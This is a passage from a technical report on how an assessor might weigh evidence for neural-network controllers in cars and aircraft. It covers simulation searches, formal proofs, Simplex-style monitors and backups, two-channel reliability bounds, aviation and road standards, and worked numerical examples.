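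A search can reveal faults anywhere in the system. Fremont and colleagues attributed only one of the six unsafe runs in the track tests to perception. That was the collision, in which the software failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. In another run, the software wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the other four, the planner kept switching between giving way and going first. A proof about the detection network would have had no bearing on five of the six runs. A network verifier is better than a search at finding tiny changes to an image, such as those an attacker might make, because a scenario description doesn't control individual pixels.

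If neither method finds a failure, the verifier's result is stronger but, for a camera, much narrower. The search does not completely cover any range of scenarios, but each run tests the whole machine on a long sequence of pictures that its own actions helped to produce. The search is probably more useful to an assessor concerned about accidents, provided that the developer drew the runs at random from realistic conditions, as the $3/n$ limit requires.

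Retraining the network invalidates both kinds of evidence, and replacing each can take a similar amount of computing time. The 4,000 taxiing runs total about 33 hours of simulated time. A thousand robustness queries, at the 100-second limit that VNN-COMP sets for small photographs, take at most 28 hours. A developer can divide either job among many computers. Track tests take more labor, since eight people needed half a day to set up a single scenario and another half day for about 25 runs. If the developer changes the brakes or the planner but not the network, the component proof still holds, but the developer has to repeat the search.

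A robustness proof needs no model of traffic or weather, so errors in a simulator can't affect it, but without such a model it can't directly rule out collisions. Proofs about collisions do need a model, often one much simpler than a simulator's, as in the cruise-control proof by Teuber and colleagues. Failures found by a search have the advantage that the developer can check them by replaying them on a track, where a crash is real however poor the simulator was. It is harder to confirm the result of a search that finds no failures.

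Searching and verification can both help with repairs. Each failure in the taxiing study came with a time of day, a cloud type and a runway position, which is how the researchers discovered the problem with shadows. A verifier's counterexamples can be just as useful when the property has a physical meaning, as they were for retraining the cruise-control network, but a picture with a few altered pixels gives no such clue to the cause. Teuber and colleagues could stop retraining once their proof covered nearly every state, but there is no comparable stopping point in a search. The best taxiing network still strayed at the intersection, and a developer might do better to make the aircraft stop before reaching it than to retrain the network again.

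## Proving the monitor and the backup instead of the network

To stop the taxiing aircraft before the intersection, a little conventional software that reads its position would be enough, and nobody would have to repair or verify the network. More generally, developers can leave the network unproved, surround it with simple parts that limit what it can do, and prove those parts. Zheng and colleagues include a layer of this kind in their October 2026 agenda.

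### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this type is the *Simplex architecture*. A main controller, which may contain a neural network, runs the machine in normal conditions. A runtime monitor checks many times a second whether the machine is close to becoming unsafe. If it is, a switch passes control to a backup controller, which may do nothing except brake. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the design to a driving instructor's car with dual controls.

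The developer has to prove something different about each part:

| Part | What the developer must prove |
|---|---|
| Main controller | Nothing about its decisions, only that it can't block or delay the other parts |
| Runtime monitor | It raises the alarm while the backup can still keep the machine safe |
| Switch | It hands over control within a known time of every alarm |
| Backup controller | It keeps the machine safe from every state in which it may receive control |

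Some of the proofs already described can be used for a monitor. For example, a developer could install Teuber and colleagues' cruise-control rule in the car as a monitor that checks each of the network's choices and brakes whenever one breaks the rule. The network could then break the rule any number of times without causing a crash, provided that the rule's assumptions hold.

Engineers disagree about how much to prove about the backup. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one school that verifies the backup, monitor and switch thoroughly in advance. Another makes no assumptions about the backup. Instead, the machine calculates during operation where the backup would take it and keeps the most recent safe plan ready. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) prove in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that such checks can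 replace an advance proof of the backup, which can then be a neural network too.

In the traditional version, once the backup takes over, it stays in control for good. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) adds rules for returning control to the network and a way to retrain it after it proposes something unsafe. Retraining would normally invalidate a proof about the network, but the safety argument here doesn't depend on such a proof.

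### Switching early enough

The hardest part of the design is usually deciding when to switch to the backup. Suppose a car approaches a parked van at 20 metres per second and must stop at least 5 metres from it. The backup brakes at 8 metres per second squared, so it needs $20^2/(2 \times 8) = 25$ metres to stop. Switching at 30 metres is too late, because any delay before the brakes act would bring the car closer than 5 metres to the van.

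The monitor checks the distance every 0.1 seconds, and the brakes take another 0.2 seconds to respond. If the distance is just acceptable at one check, 0.3 seconds may therefore pass before the car begins to slow. Nobody has proved anything about the network, so the developer has to assume that it does the worst thing possible during that time, which is to accelerate as hard as the car can, at 3 metres per second squared. The car then covers

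$$20 \times 0.3 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 3 \times 0.3^2 \approx 6.1 \text{ metres}$$

and reaches 20.9 metres per second. Braking from that speed takes $20.9^2/16 \approx 27.3$ metres. If the distance sensor can be wrong by 1 metre, the network may keep control only while the measured distance is more than

$$6.1 + 27.3 + 1 + 5 = 39.4 \text{ metres.}$$

The car could hit the van with the limit at 30 metres. The emergency brake that Dreossi and colleagues simulated has a similar weakness, because its 30-metre radar took effect too late to prevent some of the crashes.

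On a wet road, where the brakes might slow the car at only 4 metres per second squared, the same calculation gives 66.7 metres. If the car can't detect whether the road is wet, the developer has to use 66.7 metres everywhere, and on dry roads the backup will often intervene long before it needs to.

More elaborate methods try to switch to the backup later while keeping the proof. The system in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* repeatedly calculates where the car could go next, and switches when that region touches an obstacle or the region another vehicle could reach. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) derives the switching condition from a barrier certificate. In simulations of a small power grid, the neural controller stayed in control until shortly before a violation would have become unavoidable.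 For machines with many interacting parts, *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) derives each part's switching condition from its contract, which avoids analysing the whole machine at once.

### How far to trust the learned part

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) turn this practice into a general argument. Conventional safety engineering requires engineers to understand almost completely how every critical component behaves, which they consider infeasible for learned components. They therefore argue that the system should rely on those components as little as possible and back them up with a series of simpler *guards*, at least some of which can be assured by conventional methods. Nuclear plants have layered protection of this kind. In a position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems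 Engineering Approach* (2025), they complain that attention is moving from the "safe use of AI" to "safe AI".

The argument works very well for a drone that must stay inside a fixed boundary. The guard needs only the drone's position and a map, so conventional software can do the job whatever network flies the drone. A self-driving car is much harder to guard because its guard also needs the positions of other road users. Finding them generally takes learned perception, so the guard has to include the same sort of component it is supposed to protect against.

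There is therefore a good case for making the learned part itself trustworthy in cars. A guard could avoid learned perception by braking for every strong radar echo, but it would also brake for metal signs and drain covers. To reduce these false alarms, the developer needs better perception and evidence that it is reliable. A guard also can't make a network that drives badly useful. The monitored taxiing aircraft, for example, stopped constantly.

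Bloomfield and Rushby accept that systems of this kind need both approaches, and describe a range of designs between them. Their own proposals are near the end of the range where the system relies on the network least. That seems the right place to start whenever a guard can measure what it needs without a learned component, because the developer can then replace a very hard proof with an easy one. Otherwise, the developer still has to show that the learned perception is good enough for the guard.

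### What a second channel adds

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, worked out how much a simple backup can contribute to a system's reliability. Their work grew out of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, which has two protection systems, or *channels*, either of which can shut down the reactor. The main channel runs about 100,000 lines of software, and its designers had to show that it fails on at most one in 1,000 *demands*, or occasions when the reactor must shut down. The backup channel is hard-wired and much simpler.

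If two ordinary channels each fail on one demand in 1,000, they usually fail together more often than the one in a million found by multiplying their probabilities, because some demands are harder than others. Suppose 1% of demands are hard, and each channel fails on 10% of those and on no others. Each channel then fails on one demand in 1,000. Even if their failures on hard demands are independent, both fail on $0.01 \times 0.1 \times 0.1$ of all demands, which is one in 10,000.

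Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by asking a different question about the simple channel. They don't ask how often it fails, but whether it is *perfect*, meaning that it will never suffer a critical failure however long it operates. If it is perfect, the system can't fail. If it isn't, they assume the worst, which is that it fails every time the main channel does. So

$$P(\text{both fail}) \le P(\text{main channel fails}) \times P(\text{simple channel is imperfect}).$$

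Multiplying is legitimate here because perfection is a permanent fact about the simple channel. A hard demand makes the main channel more likely to fail, but it can't change whether the simple channel has a fault. If the main channel fails on one demand in 1,000 and there is a 1% chance that the simple one is imperfect, the bound is

$$10^{-3} \times 10^{-2} = 10^{-5}.$$

This is the most useful result in favour of proving the backup, because a proof, unlike ordinary testing, is strong evidence of perfection. But an assessor needs to check several conditions before using the result.

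The main channel's failure rate has to come from something like random testing on realistic demands, which Littlewood and Rushby consider feasible down to about $10^{-4}$. A local robustness proof doesn't supply this number. The 1% is a judgement. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that values between $10^{-2}$ and $10^{-4}$ are credible for a simple, thoroughly analysed channel, but in 2012 nobody had any experience of assigning them. The judgement also has to allow for a wrong specification, because a channel that correctly implements the wrong requirement isn't perfect. Even one failure in the final tests would show that the simple channel isn't perfect.

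The assessor's beliefs about the two numbers may also be linked. Someone who sees the main channel fail may begin to doubt whether the developers understood the requirements for either channel. Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a term $C$ for causes that could defeat both channels at once. They suggest $10^{-5}$ for $C$, in line with a limit used for British nuclear plants, which brings the total in the example to about $2 \times 10^{-5}$. If the developers then improved both channels to $10^{-4}$, the product would fall to $10^{-8}$, but the total would still be about $10^{-5}$. In a later paper, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues study such linked beliefs further and extend the method to channels that are only nearly perfect.

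### Needless interventions

Adding a backup reduces the risk that a car fails to brake when it needs to, but it adds a new cause of unnecessary braking. Suppose a monitor makes a car brake hard for no reason once in every 10,000 hours of driving. In a fleet of a million cars, each driven 300 hours a year, this would happen 30,000 times a year, sometimes with a lorry close behind.

Littlewood and Rushby treat a monitor's false alarms as a separate kind of failure with its own probability and consequences. If a false alarm only makes a pilot read through a checklist, a modest claim about the monitor is enough. If a false alarm is dangerous, they want either a much stronger claim, perhaps that the chance of the monitor having a fault is one in a million, or a weaker claim supported by extensive testing for false alarms.

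In 1997, the pilots of an Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor on board treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset, and the pilots' main instrument displays went blank for a while. The monitor did what its designers had specified, so a correct proof that it met its specification wouldn't have prevented the reset.

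Suppressing alarms can be dangerous too. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. An independent unit monitored the fuel levels, but the warning computer discarded its low-fuel alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably did this to prevent false alarms. They suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed between the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier and seems unlikely to cause many false alarms. In both incidents, the choice of what to monitor mattered more than whether the software was correct.

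### Shared cameras and missing fallbacks

Anything that the monitor shares with the main controller can defeat both. For a machine that operates continuously, Littlewood and Rushby give the bound

$$\text{rate of dangerous failures} \le M + F \times P,$$

where $F$ is the main controller's failure rate, $P$ is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, and $M$ is the rate of failures caused by shared parts. Suppose the main controller makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours and $P$ is one in 1,000. Without shared parts, the bound is one dangerous failure in 10 million hours. If both use the same camera, and glare makes it miss an obstacle once in 100,000 hours, the bound is about 100 times higher, and almost all of it comes from the camera. Proving more about the monitor would make practically no difference.

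The taxiing aircraft would have had this problem. When its shadow caused an error in the network's estimate of its position, a monitor that compared that estimate with the centreline could have missed the error. A monitor with its own satellite positioning could have detected the aircraft leaving the centreline. Monitors derived from assumptions about perception can sometimes detect an implausible sequence of estimates from the same camera, but they depend on an accurate model of how the aircraft moves.

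Simplex also requires a safe state that the backup can bring the system to. A reactor can shut down and a taxiing aircraft can stop, but an aircraft in flight can do neither. Littlewood and Rushby point out that a monitor in such a system only turns a wrong output into a missing one, so some other part of the aircraft has to take over the function. A backup manoeuvre can sometimes do this. In one case study by Mehmood and colleagues, neural networks fly groups of F-16 aircraft, and the runtime checks provably prevent collisions even though the networks sometimes output unsafe commands. A car in the middle lane of a motorway can stop, but stopping there is hazardous, so its backup may have to change lanes, which requires information about what is in the next lane.

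### Using a network only where a proof covers it

ACAS Xu has an unusually good fallback, because the lookup tables that its networks replace contain the intended advice. In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, Damour and colleagues (2021) use these tables to build a hybrid system in which proofs about the network determine when it may give advice.

They divide the possible encounters into boxes whose corners are entries in the table. For each box $b$, a verifier tries to prove that

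$$\text{advice}_{\text{network}}(b) \subseteq \text{advice}_{\text{table}}(b),$$

which means that any advisory the network could give anywhere in the box is one that the table also gives for that box. If the proof succeeds, the network handles the box. If it fails, the developers store that part of the table in the aircraft. In flight, a small program checks whether the current encounter falls in a stored box and uses the table if it does.

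A fast verifier settled the easy boxes in about 15 minutes, and slower, exact verifiers took two to three days for the rest. The hard boxes were mostly those in which the aircraft has to turn. The stored boxes use far less memory than the networks.

Here, proofs about components support the claim that the whole advisory system's advice always matches the table's. If the verifier can't decide about a box, the only consequence is that the aircraft needs a little more memory. A false proof is much more serious, because the system would then use the network in a box where its advice is wrong. The assessor therefore has good reason to ask about rounding errors and faults in the verifier.

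The 2021 proof covers only encounters in which the drone flies at 438 feet per second and the intruder at 414, with no vertical separation. That left 304,000 boxes to check, whereas covering all speeds would take about 37 billion. Damour and colleagues argue that the decisions are mostly similar at lower speeds, but the collisions that Bak and Tran found often involved a slow drone and a fast intruder. Also, a network that matches the table keeps the aircraft apart only if following the table's advice would keep them apart.

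Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, built open-source hybrids for two simplified collision-avoidance systems. Their networks reproduce at least 97% of the table entries, and small tables hold the rest. The complete horizontal system is almost 1,000 times smaller than its original table, and the vertical one is more than ten times smaller. They checked the networks by running them on every entry instead of using a verifier, so the check doesn't cover the space between the points in the table. The guarantee therefore applies in flight only if the system first rounds its measurements to one of those points.

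The real ACAS Xu already does this rounding, so it may not need a network at all. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) compress the tables without changing the advisory for any entry. A binary decision diagram is a branching series of yes-or-no questions in which identical branches are merged, so it saves a lot of memory when large regions of a table contain the same advisory. The compressed tables are small and fast enough for embedded computers.

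Boniol and colleagues also compared five of the older ACAS Xu networks with the tables. The networks matched the table on 92% to 99% of entries where it advises no turn, but on only 57% to 70% of entries where it advises a turn. Some of these disagreements may be harmless, such as a strong turn instead of a weak one, but an average over the whole table would not show how many occur in the encounters that matter most.

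For ACAS Xu, exact compression looks better than verifying a network, as long as the diagrams fit in memory. Neither exact compression nor the hybrid design can help with a network that reads camera images, because nobody has a table of the right answers for every image.

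## Deciding what evidence to ask for first

For most machines, an assessor has to choose among proofs about the network, proofs about the system, directed searches, random tests and proved backups, because few developers can afford all of them. Regulations settle part of the choice, but in late 2026 most aviation rules for neural networks are still drafts, and the published standards for cars leave the assessor to judge how much a proof about one component contributes.

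### What the rules ask for

An assessor of an aircraft or a car is likely to meet these documents:

| Document | Status in late 2026 | Covers | What a component proof earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-333 (formal methods for aircraft software) | Published 2011 | Software | Credit, in place of some reviews and tests |
| ED-324/ARP6983 (machine learning in aviation) | Draft | The network and its data processing, with requirements from the system | Nothing yet |
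| European guidance and rule proposal on AI in aviation | Guidance published, rules proposed | Both network and system | Permitted, with credit under study |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (AI in road vehicles) | Published 2024 | Both network and system | Permitted as evidence |
| UL 4600 (autonomous products) | Third edition, 2023 | The whole product, including its learned parts | Permitted as evidence |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 (formal methods for network robustness) | Published 2023 | Mainly the network | A method to follow, but no credit towards approving a product |

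Of the documents discussed here, only DO-333 lets a proof replace other verification work. It supplements DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software. The proof method must be sound, meaning it never reports a false property as true, and the developer must justify every assumption. The developer must still run some tests on the aircraft's own hardware.

A proof can count toward certification under DO-333 if it shows that the software meets a requirement, and engineers derive those requirements step by step from the aircraft's. A rule about when a collision-avoidance network must advise a turn could be such a requirement, but a guarantee that the label of one particular photograph stays the same when its pixels change by up to two brightness steps is unlikely to be. DO-333 was written for conventional software, however, so a developer who wants credit for a proof about a network would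 need the regulator's agreement.

There is a good reason to extend such credit to networks. DO-178C judges a set of tests partly by how much of the code they exercise. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that a single test can exercise every neuron in a network and so reach 100% coverage.

The planned standard for learned functions has two names, ARP6983 and ED-324, because two standards bodies are writing it together, SAE International in America and EUROCAE in Europe. SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the drafting committee, gave June 2026 as the publication date. In October 2026 the committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December.

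The draft treats one or more networks and the data processing they need as a single unit. A proof about the network alone therefore leaves out part of that unit, such as the code that crops and rescales a camera image. The unit's requirements come from the system around it. The first edition covers functions only up to level C on aviation's criticality scale, which rises to A for functions whose failure could be catastrophic. Developers of the most critical functions, for whom a proof might matter most, will have to wait for later guidance.

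The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its rule proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, comments closed in March 2026, and as of September the agency had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

In its existing guidance, EASA asks developers to quantify how well a network will perform on inputs it has not seen. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect developers to meet this objective with extensive tests and some theory, which may include robustness guarantees. They say EASA is exploring formal methods as an acceptable way to comply.

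In 2023 EASA and Collins Aerospace tried formal methods on the network that estimates the remaining life of an aircraft part. They concluded that proofs could help meet several of EASA's objectives, including robustness and intended behaviour, but that the tools did not yet scale well enough. *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* (Clavière, 2025) describes a more ambitious use, in which Collins divides a network's entire input space into regions and tries to prove that the error stays below a limit throughout each one. Where a proof fails, the developers add data and divide the region further. If every proof succeeds, the result covers all the inputs the network can receive, whereas a statistical bound holds only with some level of confidence. The method needs a network with a few bounded inputs, which rules out networks that take camera images.

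EASA (2026) also suggests questions that national authorities could ask developers. One of them, "How is the evidence linked to the safety assessment?", addresses the weak point of most component proofs.

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has decided case by case what evidence to accept. It reached an agreement with Collins for a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, a function at the low criticality level D. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA wants evidence about the deployed system rather than about how it was developed. For example, it asks about sensitivity, or how much the output changes when the input changes slightly, and a robustness proof could provide evidence of this. Both regulators refuse to relax their standards for a network merely because it is a small part of a larger system. A developer who adds a monitor therefore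 cannot assume that the regulator will ask for less evidence about the network.

The road standards ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 both address the whole vehicle. The first covers unsafe behaviour that the vehicle's AI parts might cause, and the second requires a safety case for the whole product. A developer can offer a proof about a component under either standard, but neither specifies how much testing the proof replaces. The National Academies are pessimistic about using such proofs for vision. They consider the provable kinds of robustness too restrictive and the methods too hard to scale, so they think verification has to rely on testing.

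ISO/IEC (2023) is the one standard specifically about proving properties of networks. It sets out how to choose and apply formal methods for robustness, and acknowledges that a local robustness guarantee around one test image does not extend to the other images in the dataset. Most of its advice concerns the network, though it does define one property that involves the surroundings. That property is reachability, which is whether an AI agent can get into a given set of states in a given environment.

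The standard is still useful for rejecting bad comparisons. It allows a developer to compare two networks' stability only if both perform the same task and were checked over the same domain for the same objective. A claim that a network "verified at 8/255" is better than one verified at 2/255 breaks this rule. A related document on verifying AI systems, ISO/IEC TS 42119-3, will also cover how those systems interact with conventional parts, but it is still a draft.

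### An upper limit on the value of a proof

Since the rules don't fix the value of a component proof, the assessor needs another way to estimate it. Let $H$ be the event that a hazard occurs during an hour of operation, and let $V$ be the event that the network violates the proved property and the violation contributes to the hazard. Then

$$P(H) = P(H \cap V) + P(H \cap \text{not } V).$$

A proof that the property holds rules out only the first term. It can therefore remove at most the share

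$$\frac{P(H \cap V)}{P(H)}$$

of the hazard's probability.

In an invented example, a car has a dangerous failure with probability $10^{-5}$ per hour, and violations of the property account for $4 \times 10^{-7}$ of that. The proof can remove at most 4% of the risk, leaving $9.6 \times 10^{-6}$. If slippery roads account for $3 \times 10^{-6}$, a measure that halves this part removes $1.5 \times 10^{-6}$, nearly four times as much as the proof can.

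The calculation should count only violations on inputs that the proof covers. Suppose missed vehicles cause a third of dangerous failures, but the developer has proved robustness only in tiny boxes around 1,000 photographs. The share to use is the tiny fraction of dangerous failures caused by missing vehicles in pictures inside those boxes, not the full third.

The figure of $4 \times 10^{-7}$ also has to include the assessor's uncertainty, because proving a property does not change the network. Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that the network violates the property, and that the violations would then cause $4 \times 10^{-6}$ dangerous failures per hour, which gives an average of $4 \times 10^{-7}$. If the verifier finds a proof, the estimated total falls from $10^{-5}$ to $9.6 \times 10^{-6}$, but the car is no safer. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the estimate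 rises to $1.36 \times 10^{-5}$, and the developer can make the car safer by repairing the network. Attempting a proof is therefore most useful when there is a real chance of finding a counterexample.

The limit is very different for a controller whose property completes a system proof. Such a proof shows that a collision can happen only if the network violates the property or one of the model's assumptions fails. If broken assumptions play a part in $1 \times 10^{-6}$ of the same invented total of $10^{-5}$, the remaining $9 \times 10^{-6}$ must involve violations of the property, so proving the property could remove up to 90% of the risk.

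The verifier may do the same amount of work in both examples. The difference comes from the system proof, but that proof would also be worth little on its own, because its premise about the network would be unproven. Crediting the two proofs separately therefore makes no sense.

Nobody will know these shares exactly, but a rough estimate is often enough. If an assessor believes that the share is between 1% and 10%, the larger causes deserve attention first even if it is 10%. Failures found by a whole-system search can help with the estimate. In track tests of the Apollo driving system, perception caused one of the six unsafe runs. Six runs are too few to give a reliable percentage, but they are enough reason for an assessor to ask about the planner before requesting more proofs about the detector.

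### Turning proofs into reliability figures

Researchers have tried to put proofs into reliability calculations more directly. One method weights robustness results by how often the machine meets each kind of input. Dong, Huang and colleagues published it in 2022 in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*. They divide the input space into small cells and estimate the probability that the network gets a random input wrong as

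$$\sum_i p_i \lambda_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that an input in service falls in cell $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the share of that cell that the network gets wrong. Where a verifier has proved that the network answers correctly throughout a cell, $\lambda_i$ is zero. In other cells, the developer can estimate it by sampling.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that proofs cover cells containing 70% of the inputs in service. Sampling finds an error rate of 0.1% in cells containing another 29%. Nobody has examined the last 1%, so a cautious assessor assumes that the network gets all of it wrong. The total is

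$$0.7 \times 0 + 0.29 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 1 \approx 0.0103.$$

Almost all of this total comes from the unexamined 1%. Even if the developer extended the proofs to every sampled cell, the total would fall only to 0.01. Looking at a few hundred pictures from the unexamined cells would help far more.

The method relies on the strong assumptions that every input in a cell has the same right answer and that the developer knows how often the machine will meet each cell. For images there are too many cells to list, so the developer must first compress each image into a few numbers, which adds another source of error. The sum also counts every mistake equally and takes the inputs as given, as does the error measure that Bensalem and colleagues define. Dong and colleagues address part of this by deriving the component's reliability target from a safety target for the whole system.

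Another method combines prior confidence in a system with a record of failure-free operation. Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues applied it to self-driving cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). Before any testing, the assessor states how confident they are that the failure rate is below some very low level. The calculation then uses the worst case for everything the assessor has not stated.

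In the simplest version, the assessor has confidence $\theta$ that the system never fails. If it does fail sometimes, its failure rate per run could be anything. The worst case for a claim that the rate is no higher than $p$ is a rate just above $p$, because such a system is the most likely to survive the tests while still breaking the claim. After $n$ runs without a failure, the probability that the claim is false is therefore at most

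$$\frac{(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}{\theta + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}.$$

For 95% confidence that the system fails in no more than one run in 10,000, this formula requires:

| Prior confidence that the system never fails | Runs without a failure |
|---|---|
| 10% | 51,400 |
| 50% | 29,400 |
| 80% | 15,600 |
| 90% | 7,500 |
| 95% | None |

The $3/n$ rule, which uses no prior confidence, requires about 30,000 runs. Evidence that leaves the assessor only half convinced therefore saves almost no testing, and a sceptical assessor needs more than 30,000 runs. The saving is large only when prior confidence is high.

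This calculation requires independent runs that represent real use, a constant failure rate, and confidence in the whole system. A robustness proof for a detection network can hardly raise that confidence, because the system can fail in many other ways. For a small controller with a system proof, $\theta$ depends mostly on how far the assessor trusts the model and the specification. In the last row of the table, that trust replaces testing altogether, so the assessor ought to ask where the 95% came from.

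### An order of questions

The assessor can save a lot of work by beginning with questions that are cheap to answer and may make the others unnecessary:

| | Question | Answer that should stop or redirect the work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which hazard does the evidence concern, and how rare must it be? | The developer cannot name one. Ask for a hazard analysis and set the proof aside. |
| 2 | What did a search of the whole system find? | It found failures, so repair those first. If nobody has searched, do that before proving anything else. |
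| 3 | Can a simple part prevent the hazard without relying on the network? | Yes. Ask for a proof of that part and for evidence about its false alarms. |
| 4 | What share of the hazard passes through violations of the property? | A few percent. Turn to the larger causes. |
| 5 | Does an argument lead from the property to the system's requirement? | No. Derive a property from the requirement, or treat the proof as a test result. |
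| 6 | Do the proved inputs include those the machine will meet? | Only small regions around examples. Treat the results as a sample, and ask how the developer chose it. |
| 7 | Has anyone measured what the system model assumes? | No. Collect the measurements before relying on the system proof. |
| 8 | Does the proof apply to the program that will run, and can anyone check the verifier's result? | No. Repeat the proof for the deployed version, or check it with another tool. |

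Safety engineers ordinarily start with the hazard. The National Academies list hazard analysis first among the steps in a safety assessment, well before verification. The search for failures comes early because one reproducible failure shows that the system needs more work, whatever has been proved about its components. If the search finds nothing, the assessor goes on to the later questions.

The last question covers faults that can make the deployed program behave differently from the verified network. It comes last because checking for rounding errors is pointless if the proof is irrelevant. But if the network comes from a supplier who might have tampered with it, the assessor should ask this question first.

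The required failure rate affects how much evidence to ask for at every step. If the requirement is one dangerous failure in a billion hours, random testing alone cannot show that the system meets it, and the assessor will need proofs, independent backups or both. If one failure in 10,000 runs is acceptable, 30,000 representative runs may take less work than a proof and be easier to defend.

### A small controller with a known vehicle model

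Suppose a developer presents a cruise-control network with a few hundred neurons. A radar gives it the gap to the car ahead and the closing speed, and the network chooses an acceleration. The developer has proved that every acceleration the network chooses satisfies a control rule, and that a car following the rule never hits the car ahead.

The first few questions have favourable answers. The hazard is a collision with the car in front. A search over two inputs takes little time and finds nothing. The control rule can also serve as a monitor, a simple part that could prevent the collision. The proof about the network then has a new use, because it shows that the monitor will not intervene as long as the software works as modelled.

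Most collisions possible in the model involve a violation of the property, an argument connects the property to the requirement, and the proof covers the whole operating range. The seventh question is the problem, because the system proof assumes that the car ahead keeps a constant speed, as Teuber and colleagues' proof did.

A short calculation shows how much this matters. The car travels at 30 metres per second and the one ahead at 25, and both can brake at 8 metres per second squared. If the car ahead never brakes, the car behind only has to lose 5 metres per second, so it needs a gap of

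$$\frac{5^2}{2 \times 8} \approx 1.6 \text{ metres.}$$

If the car ahead brakes to a stop, the car behind must stop too. Ignoring any delay, it needs

$$\frac{30^2}{2 \times 8} - \frac{25^2}{2 \times 8} \approx 17.2 \text{ metres.}$$

The proved rule would allow the car to follow at 2 metres, where it would crash if the driver in front braked hard. The assessor should therefore send the proof back, even though nothing is wrong with the verifier, the network or the mathematics.

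The repair is manageable. The developer needs a new control rule that uses the speeds of both cars, a network that receives both speeds, and a new component proof. After that, the most useful evidence would be measurements of radar errors, delays, and braking strength on wet and dry roads. For this machine, an assessor should ask for the system proof and the component proof early and together, then spend most of the remaining effort on the model. Random tests of the complete car are still necessary because they can reveal something the model leaves out.

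### A camera-based detector

Now suppose the developer presents an emergency brake that relies on a camera for anything beyond the range of its radar. The evidence is 1,000 proofs of local robustness, each for a photograph of a vehicle.

The hazard is again clear, as the car could run into a stationary vehicle. But if nobody has searched the whole system for failures, the assessor should stop at the second question and ask for a search. A simulator can reveal in days failures such as missed vehicles in shadow or at unusual angles, which none of the 1,000 proofs addresses. The developer should then confirm the worst failures on a track.

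The answer to the third question might shift the work away from the network entirely. If a radar with a longer range would let the car stop without the camera, proving the conventional braking software correct may achieve more than any amount of work on the network. But if the new radar causes too many false alarms, the car still needs the camera, and the inquiry into the network continues.

At the fourth question, the developer can map the region of uncertainty, as Dreossi and colleagues did, and discard the photographs outside it. The proofs about the remaining photographs cover almost none of the pictures the camera will record, so they can remove almost none of the hazard. No argument connects the proofs to the stopping distance either. The developer could derive a requirement on the network from that distance, but would have to test whether the network meets it rather than prove that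 it does.

The assessor should therefore ask first for the search, then for a map of where detection matters, and then for many representative tests in that region. Additional robustness proofs should come near the end of the list.

The proofs would be a higher priority if the hazard analysis included someone deliberately altering the camera's digital images. They would also be a higher priority if they covered changes that happen in service, such as a range of brightness, and the developer had shown that those changes cause missed vehicles. Either case would change the answer to the fourth question, but not the order of the questions.

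### When proofs become cheap

Some of these recommendations depend on proofs taking a lot of work, and part of that work is shrinking quickly because AI systems now write proofs that a computer can check. *Colombo* (2026) describes a research system that turns mathematical arguments into proofs in Lean, whose small central program, the kernel, checks every step. Engineers could use similar systems to write the proofs that connect a network's property to a vehicle's behaviour, which until now have taken experts a lot of time. AI can also help build verification tools, as it did with Vibecheck.

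An assessor does not have to trust an AI system that writes a proof if an independent program checks the result. EASA similarly suggests that an AI tool may not need its own approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but that otherwise it should be approved to a degree that matches the risk. The crosswind proof does not fully meet this condition, because Agda accepts the network verifier's result without checking it.

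The checker also cannot establish whether the theorem is the one the developer needed. *Colombo* therefore adds a separate step that compares each formal statement with the claim it is meant to express, including its assumptions, the ranges it covers and its conclusion.

The same example shows how easily a statement can go wrong. The property is $|f(x,y) + 2x - y| < 1.25$, with both readings in metres from the centre of the road, but the network receives readings rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose an AI system applies the formula to the rescaled readings by mistake. For a car that has stayed 2.9 metres to one side for two steps, both rescaled readings are 0.8625. The mistaken formula allows the network to output zero, because $2 \times 0.8625 - 0.8625 = 0.8625$, which is less than 1.25. In metres the same expression gives 2.9, which is more than 1.25, so the real property rules out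 an output of zero. If the network does output zero and the wind rises by 1, the car moves to 3.9 metres and leaves the road. A proof assistant would still accept a correct proof of the mistaken statement.

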